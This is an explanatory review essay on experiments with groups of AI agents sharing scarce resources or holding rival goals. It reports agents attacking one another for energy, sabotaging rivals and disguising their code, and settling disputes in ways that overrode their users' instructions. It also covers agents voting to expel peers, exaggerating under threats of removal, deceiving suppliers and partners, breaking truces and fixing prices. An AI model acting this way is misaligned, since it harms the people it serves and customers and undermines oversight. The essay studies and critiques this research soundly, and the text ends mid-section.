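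*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game with four agents and a pool of $120. GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4o-mini sustained the pool in all five runs, but o4-mini did so in only two. The payoffs made restraint easier than in GovSim. In each round, an agent scored a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore raised its score by only 0.25, because it gained 1 from the extra money and lost 0.75 from the smaller pool. In GovSim, an agent keeps its whole catch and earns nothing from the fish it leaves until later, which may be why GPT-4o-mini failed there.

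Agents that showed restraint in groups of equals didn't do so in unequal groups. When one agent could move last and take as much as it liked, groups of GPT-5 agents never completed the 12 rounds, and survival rates fell by 77% on average across six models.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) varied how much there was to share, which neither of these experiments did. It used a version of the lake where each of five agents needs seven units per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings and leaves the game for good when they run out. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each one five times at every level of scarcity.

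| | Plenty | No slack | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest capacity of the lake | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Sustainable catch at that capacity | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Catch that five agents need | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Runs that lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |

The zero in the last column was almost inevitable, since fishing alone couldn't feed everyone. The middle column is more informative because the group could have survived by saving its early surplus, though that plan left no room for mistakes. Even with plenty, nearly half the runs failed. Newer models can still mismanage a shared resource, but the eight models included several small ones, and a group of the strongest current models might do better.

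Agents can overuse a shared resource even when self-interest would lead them to preserve it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents overdrew a shared energy reserve. Under the standard settings, self-interested players who each chose their best strategy would have sustained the reserve, and the agents would have done better by playing that way.

### Deciding who has to go

In another part of his experiment, Rehm let the agents make laws. They wrote each proposal as a short program and voted on it after software had tested it and shown its likely effects. With plenty of fish, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With too few fish, it raised the share only from 0% to 2.5%.

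A lake that yields 28 units can feed exactly four agents, so removing one would let the others live. Laws whose preview named an agent to expel made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed.

Agents were less protective when they didn't have to see a name, so these votes may not reflect loyalty. Rehm put several versions of one expulsion law to a vote. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap, even though most then described the expulsion in their own words. Self-interest also mattered. In seven of the eight models, agents were more likely to support their own proposal when it expelled someone else rather than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they named a peer and 3% when they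 named itself.

A reserve of 100 units made expulsion less necessary. At the lake's lowest capacity, five agents fall seven units short each round, or 84 over the whole game, so the reserve was large enough to save everyone. The share of runs without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The other 29 groups failed even though the reserve was available, because the agents first had to pass a law to distribute it.

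Letting the agents reason for longer also produced eleven successes, but in all eleven the group expelled members. A company that looked only at the survival rate couldn't tell a group that shared its reserve from one that expelled members.

### When agents can attack

Other simulations let agents take supplies by force. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid where they used energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. The design follows Sugarscape, an older simulation of simple creatures that compete for food. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. Their instructions explained the rules but didn't tell them to survive. When energy was abundant, agents reproduced and shared without being told to.

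In the harshest test, two agents began next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more available. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4 shared in only 17%, so the results don't show that Claude models in general are generous under scarcity.

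The percentages are less precise than they look. All are multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages and spreads for sharing are consistent with six trials per model. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five, so its true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%, and the rate for each Gemini model from about 12% to 88%.

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of genuine survival instincts. As support, they point out that GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." But one would expect a survival instinct to appear across many settings, and the drop fits at least as well with an agent playing whatever role the text suggests. Agents had already read in the original prompt that they could "attack and kill" others for energy, and the reply form they filled in every turn included a question about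 whom they wanted to attack. With six trials per condition, even GPT-4o's large drop falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking when the same sentence was added, while Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change.

### When thinking costs energy

Real agents need computing power to think, and somebody has to pay for it. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made this cost a condition of survival. Five agents running on small open models live through 30 simulated days, and each one pays for every token it generates, including its private reasoning:

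*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

Here *C* is the energy used, *T* the number of tokens and *S* the model's size in billions of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters uses 300 units of energy to generate 10,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses 450. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

Each day, the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each independently chooses to attempt one of 12 jobs, donate energy or stay idle. The jobs are multiple-choice exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward, so they benefit from choosing different ones. Hansen and colleagues instructed the agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of the group. They ran each version five times.

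The table shows the average number of days, out of 30, that the two larger models stayed active. The last column shows the share of Gemma 4's actions under the shared goal that were donations.

| Version | Qwen3-8B: own goal / shared goal | Qwen3.5-9B: own goal / shared goal | Gemma 4 donates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0 / 19.2 | 5.2 / 10.4 | 29% |
| Same token price for all models | 30.0 / 30.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 0% |
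| No discussion | 27.2 / 30.0 | 15.6 / 23.6 | 13% |
| No memory | 15.2 / 20.4 | 12.6 / 15.4 | 16% |
| Half as many jobs | 9.2 / 14.0 | 7.2 / 9.8 | 24% |

Agents with individual goals almost never donated. When the agents shared a goal, the smaller models spent energy reviving the larger ones, sometimes until they had none left. Gemma 4 shut down in two of the five standard runs with the shared goal and in none with the individual goal.

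This generosity probably didn't serve the agents' goal. Qwen3.5-9B received 31 donations across the five standard runs but earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so reviving it tended to reduce the group's total energy. The donors could see its recent results, but they may have misjudged its prospects or valued keeping it active for its own sake.

Without discussion, agents chose the same job as another agent about 21 times per run, compared with 13 under the individual goal and 9 under the shared one. But the larger models survived longer without discussion, because the agents no longer spent energy on recommendations. Agents that couldn't remember earlier days attempted more of the hardest jobs, apparently because they couldn't learn from their failures.

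Halving the number of jobs caused no general collapse. Under individual goals, the three smaller models stayed active throughout, and under the shared goal, two of them earned more per unit spent than in the standard version. But there were still six jobs for five agents, and often fewer than five were active, so a harder test would offer fewer jobs than agents.

In a further version, an agent could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across all runs and always under the individual goal. The agents were more willing to give self-serving advice than to make jobs worthless. With individual goals, they more often recommended one job to several others while planning to avoid it themselves. Each version had five runs and results varied widely between them, so these patterns are better treated as hypotheses about small models than as measured effects.

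### Is there a best amount of pressure?

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) argues that moderate scarcity produces the most cooperation. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is best under medium stress, so a graph of performance against stress looks like an upside-down U. In the experiment, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a grid and could trade or fight. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died if its food ran out. Games lasted up to 60 turns.

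| Upkeep | Completed trades | Turns played | Trades per turn | Trading as a share of actions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 0.18 | 2.8% | 76 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 4.4% | 85 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 3.9% | 63 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 8.4% | 61 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 6.5% | 39 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 9.5% | 19 |

The number of trades does rise and then fall. But at an upkeep of 7, agents died so quickly that the game ended after 20 turns and 201 actions, compared with 648 actions at an upkeep of 2. While alive, they traded more often, completing about 4 trades per 100 actions instead of fewer than 2. Pasichnyk acknowledges that the falling number of actions distorts the percentages, but prefers the total number of trades as a measure of cooperation. That total depends on how long an agent and its partners live as well as on its willingness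 to trade.

The peak also depends on a single game. Only the lowest upkeep was run twice, and a configuration error left no run at an upkeep of 3. Pasichnyk infers from the two similar results, 11 and 12 trades, that chance matters little. Two games with plenty of food can't establish that, especially for games in which one early death can remove a regular trading partner. There are too few runs to support a law, even for this one model. A better test would run each level many times and count trades per turn that each agent was alive.

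Attacks made up roughly 12–13% of actions at an upkeep of 2 and 9.5% at an upkeep of 7, so they provide no evidence that hunger made these agents more violent. In an additional low-upkeep game where agents could reproduce, there were no attacks, which Pasichnyk attributes to competition for mates. But that was one run on a smaller grid with different actions and rules, so any of those changes could be the cause.

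### A jammed queue

Agents can also ruin a shared system without intending harm. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

Suppose ten agents request places equally often and the system picks requests at random. Each gets 10% of the places. If one agent doubles its rate, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If all ten double their rates, each share returns to 10%, but the system has to handle twice as many requests. If requests keep increasing, handling them eventually leaves little capacity for the jobs themselves.

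Copies of one model make this worse because they tend to find the same solution at the same time. A whole group asking constantly can stop the system, while a single agent doing so would only be a nuisance. The central forum that Anthropic suggests for settling shared rules could prevent this if the agents followed those rules. Engineers could also limit how often each agent may ask, which wouldn't require the agents to cooperate.

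### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in experimental design, such as whether the agents could communicate. In GovSim, four of the better models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't talk. When they could, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. The agents in Anthropic's queue had no channel for agreeing on a similar limit. But the mixed fishing groups and the Energy Society show that talking helps only if it comes early enough and uses fewer resources than it saves.

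The experiments also differ in what an agent gets back for helping. An agent that holds back on the lake benefits later if the others hold back too. In the Energy Society, a donation can serve the donor's goal only when the group shares that goal, and agents almost stopped donating when it didn't. In the two-agent Sugarscape trials, the recipient had no energy source, so it couldn't return a gift. But agents can help without getting anything back, as those on the shared server described earlier did when they gave up places for a newcomer that had nothing to offer.

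The risk of death accompanied both help and attacks. When all models in the Energy Society used the same amount of energy per token, none ran out and none donated, so the danger of shutdown seems to have prompted the donations made under other conditions. In Sugarscape, the danger of death accompanied attacks. This may be because aggression was more rewarding in Sugarscape, where an agent could attack in addition to its normal move and took the victim's energy. Sabotage in the Energy Society used up energy and the agent's action for the day, and earned it nothing.

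Wording can matter as much as any of these rules. Curvo and colleagues kept the arithmetic the same but replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish builds up and residents have to remove it. Eight of 11 models kept the house livable in every run, although only three of the same 11 had saved the lake. The researchers suggest that the models try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Another possibility is that models tend to do a lot of whatever activity the prompt describes, which would deplete the lake but keep the house clean.

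Rehm's experiment suggests that wording matters most when resources are scarcest. He asked agents whether they would approve a law that removed them from the group, and added a short note to the prompt, such as a reminder of their duty to the community or of their own interest. With plenty of fish, approval under five versions of the prompt differed by at most 9 percentage points. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the gap grew to nearly 90 points. If an experiment tests scarcity with only one prompt, its results may reflect the prompt's wording more than the model. Researchers could check this by testing each level of scarcity with several neutral wordings, while keeping the available actions and communication channels the same.

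## What happens when agents have rival goals?

Even when nothing is scarce, agents whose goals conflict often sabotage or outmanoeuvre one another at first. Some recent models are much better at ending such conflicts, but the agreements they reach can be bad for the people they work for or the customers they serve.

### Three agents and one program

In Anthropic's contradictory-task experiment, three instances of one Claude model had to move the same Python program to different languages, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each worked from its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model. It says a behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the case.

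An agent in this position finds that somebody keeps interfering with its work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though a colleague with a conflicting assignment could also explain the interference.

Suspicion of sabotage can be self-fulfilling. Suppose an agent first thinks a conflicting assignment is four times as likely as sabotage. Then somebody shuts down its programs, which it thinks a saboteur is 12 times as likely to do as a colleague with a conflicting assignment. It should now think sabotage is three times as likely as a conflicting assignment. If it retaliates by shutting down the others' programs, it gives them the same reason to suspect it.

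The agents' methods became steadily more aggressive. They disabled each other's accounts, ran software that kept stopping their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's or as routine system software. An agent that cared only about finishing its own task would also have reason to stop the others from undoing its work, so this behavior isn't evidence that the agents wanted to beat one another for its own sake.

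### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. In some, one agent settled the conflict by force, usually by removing the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up and refused to take part, which Anthropic calls passivity. A truce required all three agents to agree on a resolution. In the remaining runs, the agents never settled the conflict.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

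Many of the truces began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in the notes attached to their code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself by hiding a program from them.

The 98% figure describes how the runs ended, and agents can behave quite differently along the way. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative, because they can also use force more quickly. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that removing the others' access might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make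 the program unusable. Recording each run's most harmful action as well as its outcome would show whether newer models fight less or just make peace afterwards.

Anthropic suspects that settling a conflict depends partly on whether a model considers how the others see the situation, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. Being copies of the same model may also have helped the Mythos 5 agents, since a proposal that seems fair to one copy is likely to seem fair to the others. The older models were also grouped with copies of themselves and still failed, so similarity can't be enough by itself. Testing Mythos 5 in a group with agents from other developers would show how much its success depends on having similar partners.

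### Tournaments that the agents invented

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament, agreeing to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. In the run Anthropic describes, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up control of the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

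The Rust agent had to understand the other agents well to choose measures they would accept. So the ability that Anthropic thinks helps agents make peace can also help one of them get terms that favour it.

A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, argues that the truce harmed the agents' users, since two of the three didn't get what they had asked for. But the program could end up in only one language, so any settlement would have disappointed two users. The stronger objection is that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. The fastest language isn't necessarily best for a company whose programmers know another one. A tournament could still be useful if the agents presented its results to their users and let them decide.

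Anthropic counts both the tournaments and the requests for a person to step in as truces. The 98% therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting. The share of runs in which they referred the decision to a human could be much lower.

The experiment also can't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. As the commentary points out, the researchers created the contradiction and gave the agents enough control over the machines to shut each other out. The commentary recommends withholding that control and giving an outside authority the power to stop work when instructions conflict. An organiser with real authority could also have chosen one language before work began.

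### Arguing to stay on the platform

In the contradictory-task experiment, the conflict came from the agents' tasks, whereas in *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) created rivalry between agents working on the same question. They compared ordinary debates with debates in which they told each agent that only one could win, that it would win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". They also told the agents that completing the task came first.

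The four debaters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, which all have successors now. They answered factual questions that required extensive searching, wrote research proposals, and wrote persuasive essays. A language model scored their answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work, and personal attacks, and Ma and colleagues combined the four scores into one for "over-competition". In a third version, a fair judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

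| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Survival threat | Threat with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Factual questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

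The threat had a much larger effect on proposals and essays than on factual questions. Proposals and essays have no correct answer, so agents had more room to promote themselves and attack their rivals. Exaggeration increased most, followed by inflammatory language and then personal attacks. The agents also went off topic much more often in the essay debates.

It is less clear that attacking one another made the agents less accurate. Under the threat, accuracy on factual questions fell only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20, and with ten agents it was 0.23. Adding the fair judge brought over-competition on these questions almost back to its ordinary level but halved accuracy to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents agree sooner and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. A polite debate can therefore be less accurate than a hostile one, which fits the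 earlier evidence that agents give up correct answers when they conform.

The fall in factuality on the other tasks was larger, but the measure of factuality overlaps with the exaggeration that is supposed to have caused the fall. Software extracted each claim from an answer, searched for evidence and rated the claim as true, partly true or false. An agent that boasts makes more claims that no evidence supports, so exaggeration could lower the score even if the substance of the answer were just as good.

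The agents' tactics depended on who judged them. They used much more flattery when the judge favoured particular agents regardless of the quality of their work. When the agents judged each other by voting for the worst proposal, they became less aggressive in debate. But as the group eliminated members over successive rounds, more of them used their votes to blame a rival to protect themselves.

Ma and colleagues attribute the hostility to a survival instinct. But their instructions combined a single winner, an evaluator to impress and the threat of removal, so an agent could have exaggerated just to persuade the evaluator. Repeating the debates without the sentence about removal would show how much the threat contributed.

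After each debate, the researchers told every agent that it had won and, separately, that it had lost, and asked about its conduct each time. Most praised their rivals, although Gemini criticised them in about 60% of its answers when told it had won. When told they had lost, o3 and Grok 4 blamed the rules for their own excessive competitiveness in 86% and 88% of cases, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4 almost always blamed themselves. The researchers' conclusion that losers tended to blame the rules therefore holds for only two of the four models. These answers are weak evidence of a model's attitude, since the same agent gave different accounts depending on the result it was told.

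### Rival vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, makes a similar threat in a much longer contest. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. The company tells them to maximise their profits relative to one another's and warns that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down.

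Anthropic published results from this test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the model competed with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Andon Labs found it substantially more aggressive than either. It turned one competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that the supplier hadn't charged for.

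Selling stock to a competitor could benefit both sides, but it also gave the supplier a way to control its customer. From the early emails alone, the sale might look like simple cooperation. The agent had a reason to seek that control because its instructions rewarded it for doing better than its rivals, not just for doing well. The result is therefore good evidence of how far the model would go to win, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model would compete without such a goal.

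Anthropic says it regrets that it couldn't have the final version tested. It expects that version to behave at least modestly better because of results from other internal tests, but most of those tests don't combine several agents with long tasks.

Aggressive tactics declined and then reappeared in later Claude models. Andon Labs reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using them, though it also earned less. In the company's next test, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 again planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. Greater capability alone doesn't explain this pattern, so training probably matters too.

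### Alliances that form and break

An agent that wants to beat its rivals may still need their help for a while. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a board game based on *Risk*. Four players move troops around a map of 12 territories. Each has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can see only the territories they hold and those next to them.

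Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can promise to share information, to send troops to strengthen each other's positions, or not to attack, but the rules don't enforce these promises. Any alliance has to end before the game does, because there can be only one winner.

In one game, Yellow allied with both Blue and Green while hiding from Blue that their objectives conflicted. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and restored the alliance because Blue's troops were still useful. Yellow finally attacked Blue and won. For much of the game, Yellow and Blue would have looked like reliable partners.

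#### How people played

O'Neill and colleagues had 40 people play 82 games in total, each against three AI agents. They then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions. The agents used six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

| | People | AI agents on average | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
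| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Different opponents negotiated with | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People bargained harder than the agents and gave less away. They promised troops in about one deal in 16, while the average agent made roughly one such promise for every two or three deals. But generosity didn't necessarily make an agent lose, since Gemini 3.1 Pro promised troops more often than the average agent and won about as often as people did.

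The paper's abstract describes people as "significantly less reliable partners" than AI agents, but the results support this only for the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between people and the average agent (65.4% against 70.2%) could easily be due to chance.

An agent can also honor its agreements and still be dishonest, for example by keeping a promise not to attack while lying about its objective. The researchers compared agents' messages with their private reasoning and found deception in 20% of negotiations on average, and in 31% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They couldn't calculate a comparable rate for people because they had no record of people's thoughts.

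#### What changed an agent's chances

O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's rules or instructions at a time, using 162 starting positions. An agent that couldn't negotiate won 12.3% of its games, compared with 22.2% normally. Its three opponents could still make alliances with each other, so this shows the disadvantage of being left out. It doesn't establish that negotiation benefits a group as a whole.

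An agent told to deal with only one opponent kept 77.0% of its agreements instead of 70.6%. Its win rate fell to 16.7%, though that drop could be due to chance. Dealing repeatedly with one partner may therefore make an agent more reliable without making it more successful.

Telling an agent to demand better terms or to seek more troops from others raised its win rate to 30.9%. Telling it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7% and lowered the share of agreements it kept to 62.2%. The other agents didn't adapt enough to remove this advantage. But each game has only one winner, so these gains meant fewer wins for the opponents. If all four agents followed the same advice, they couldn't all win more often, and they might become more suspicious of every offer.

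The instructions may also have encouraged some of the scheming, because the action that opens a private conversation was named "Collude". Renaming it "Talk" would be an easy way to check whether the word affected how often agents deceived or betrayed one another.

### When sellers stop competing

Some rivals can do better by not competing, as sellers do when they agree to keep prices high. Anthropic tested this with three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices at the same time. Each agent had the same wholesale costs and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

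Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for a product and agree to charge 15, and 100 buyers choose the cheapest seller or divide equally if prices are the same. Each seller gets 25 buyers and earns 25 × 5 = 125 per round. If one breaks the agreement and charges 14.99, it gets all 100 buyers and earns 100 × 4.99 = 499 in that round.

Suppose the others respond by cutting their prices to cost for the rest of the game, so that nobody earns anything more. If *d* is the chance that another round follows, a seller that keeps to the agreement can expect 125/(1 − *d*). Keeping to it is at least as good as undercutting when

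125/(1 − *d*) ≥ 499

which means that *d* must be at least 1 − 125/499, or about 0.75. At 0.9, for example, a loyal seller can expect 1,250 in total and one that undercuts only 499.

If we ignore the penny, the threshold for *n* sellers is 1 − 1/*n*. It rises from about 0.67 for three sellers to 0.875 for eight, because a seller in a larger group gains more by taking everyone's customers. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so a price of 13 would be as easy to sustain as one of 15. The sellers therefore still have to settle on a particular price, which a private channel makes easy.

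#### A price floor that failed

Whether undercutting pays off depends heavily on how the other sellers respond. If they match 14.99 in the next round and stay there, the seller that cut first gains 374 once and then loses only 0.25 per round, so it should undercut unless the game is almost certain to continue. But if they can match its price before any customers buy, it gains nothing. Fast automatic matching could therefore keep prices high even without the threat of a price war.

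*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 game of the Vending-Bench Arena in which three competing agents each paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three had been sharing customers equally, this would have almost tripled its profit for as long as the others kept their price. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened.

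Opus 5 soon used the same tactic. According to *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, a news report on the test, the model's private reasoning included plans to propose truces and break them immediately. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the third agent, Kimi K3. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later made similar proposals.

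The agents' goal helps explain why these agreements were so fragile. A price floor that raises every seller's profit equally doesn't help any of them finish first, but it gives each one a chance to undercut the others while they stick to the agreement. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game had instructions to maximise their own profits, so they had more reason to maintain a shared price.

#### How often it happens

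Several Claude models have fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulations. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models. In an arena contest between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

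The latest results are more encouraging. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models named in the title played four arena games without colluding. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and finished with $10,530 on average, about $2,400 more than either rival, so an agent can do well without colluding. But all three models deceived their suppliers. Four games is also a small sample, since models that colluded in half of all games would still have about a 6% chance of playing four without doing so.

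A model's results are also hard to compare across these games because its opponents change. A cartel needs at least two willing members, so an agent may appear law-abiding because no other agent accepted its offer to collude.

### Is silent matching collusion?

When Anthropic removed every direct channel between sellers in its pricing game, they still matched each other's prices to the penny. They could see one another's prices on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers in a fiercely competitive market also tend to charge the same price, one close to their costs. Anthropic doesn't give the price at which these sellers matched, which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

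Even if the price was well above cost, it could have come from what economists call tacit collusion, where sellers hold back because undercutting would start a price war. It could also have come from imitation of the prices on the board, or from correlated choice. Three changes to the game would help to separate these explanations:

| Change to the game | Tacit collusion | Imitation | Correlated choice |
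|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sellers' prices from each other | Prices tend to fall, because sellers can't tell who undercut | Matching stops | Matching continues |
| Force one seller to cut its price once | Others punish the cut, then return to the high price | Others copy the cut | Others don't respond |
| Make another round unlikely | Sellers undercut | Sellers keep copying | All copies change, or none do |

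The result for a forced cut assumes that the other sellers don't know somebody forced it.

There is good evidence that pricing software simpler than language models can learn tacit collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites earlier research in which programs trained by trial and error learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, whose margins increased after they adopted pricing algorithms. These programs learned from many rounds of play, though, so the same outcome among language-model agents could have a different cause.

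*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models with a short instruction to maximise profit reached high prices within a few dozen periods. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another in which agents with a lasting memory divided markets without communicating directly, each specialising in different products. Dividing a market is hard to explain as simple imitation, because the agents have to do different things.

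*Who Leads and Who Collects* also partly tests the role of correlated choice. It put Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models in the same four-seller market, using each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. Mixing the models didn't in itself reduce collusion, so sellers don't have to be copies of the same model to keep prices high. But models from different developers may still share habits from similar training data, and the most capable models may behave differently.

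The study measured collusion with a profit index that is 0 when sellers earn what they would in a competitive market and 1 when they earn what a monopoly would. Suppose the 100 buyers in the earlier example would each pay up to 20. A monopoly would then earn 1,000 per round, and the four sellers charging 15 earn 500 between them, for an index of 0.5. The index also falls when prices are so high that customers stop buying. To avoid mistaking this for competition, the study separately recorded whether prices were above the monopoly level.

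One participant could determine how high prices went or how stable they were. A market with four different models may therefore be less protected than it looks, because one agent can set the pattern the others follow. The result also suggests that one agent determined to compete might keep prices down, much as one undercutting agent broke the price floor in the vending game.

The answer also depends on the definition of collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as AI systems producing prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. Under that definition, all three explanations count as collusion, because only the outcome matters. If collusion requires agents to cooperate against their customers, correlated choice doesn't qualify, and simple copying probably doesn't either.

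Customers pay the same high price in each case, but different measures would bring it down. Blocking private messages makes it harder for agents to agree on a price floor, but it did not stop Anthropic's sellers from matching prices. Delaying the publication of prices could make tacit collusion and imitation harder, but customers would also find it harder to compare sellers. If the agents were choosing the same price independently, a delay wouldn't help, and a regulator or company would have to change the models, their instructions or the information they share.

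## What happens when one of the agents lies or exploits the others?

Agents that cooperate by default are easy to exploit. In experiments from 2026, the best models could usually work around a source that lied. Weaker models trusted the liar or gave away a secret in return for help, and one leading model copied teammates who broke a rule. Some agents notice cheating and object, but they achieve little without a way to stop it.

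The table gives total scores after 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defects, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent's policy | Agent's total | Exploiter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 100 |
| Tit for tat | 19 | 24 |
| Always defect | 20 | 20 |

An agent that reciprocates loses only the first round. The exploiter gains little from exploiting it, since two cooperators would have earned 60 points each. But this protection depends on meeting the same partner again. If the exploiter plays one round each with 20 strangers who all use tit for tat, it gets 5 points from each, for a total of 100.

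Reciprocity also depends on seeing what the partner did, and a successful lie hides that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists both weaknesses among seven factors that make groups of agents risky. The two are information asymmetry, where one agent knows something that another doesn't, and the commitment problem, where an agent can't bind itself to a promise.

### Finding the liar among four scouts

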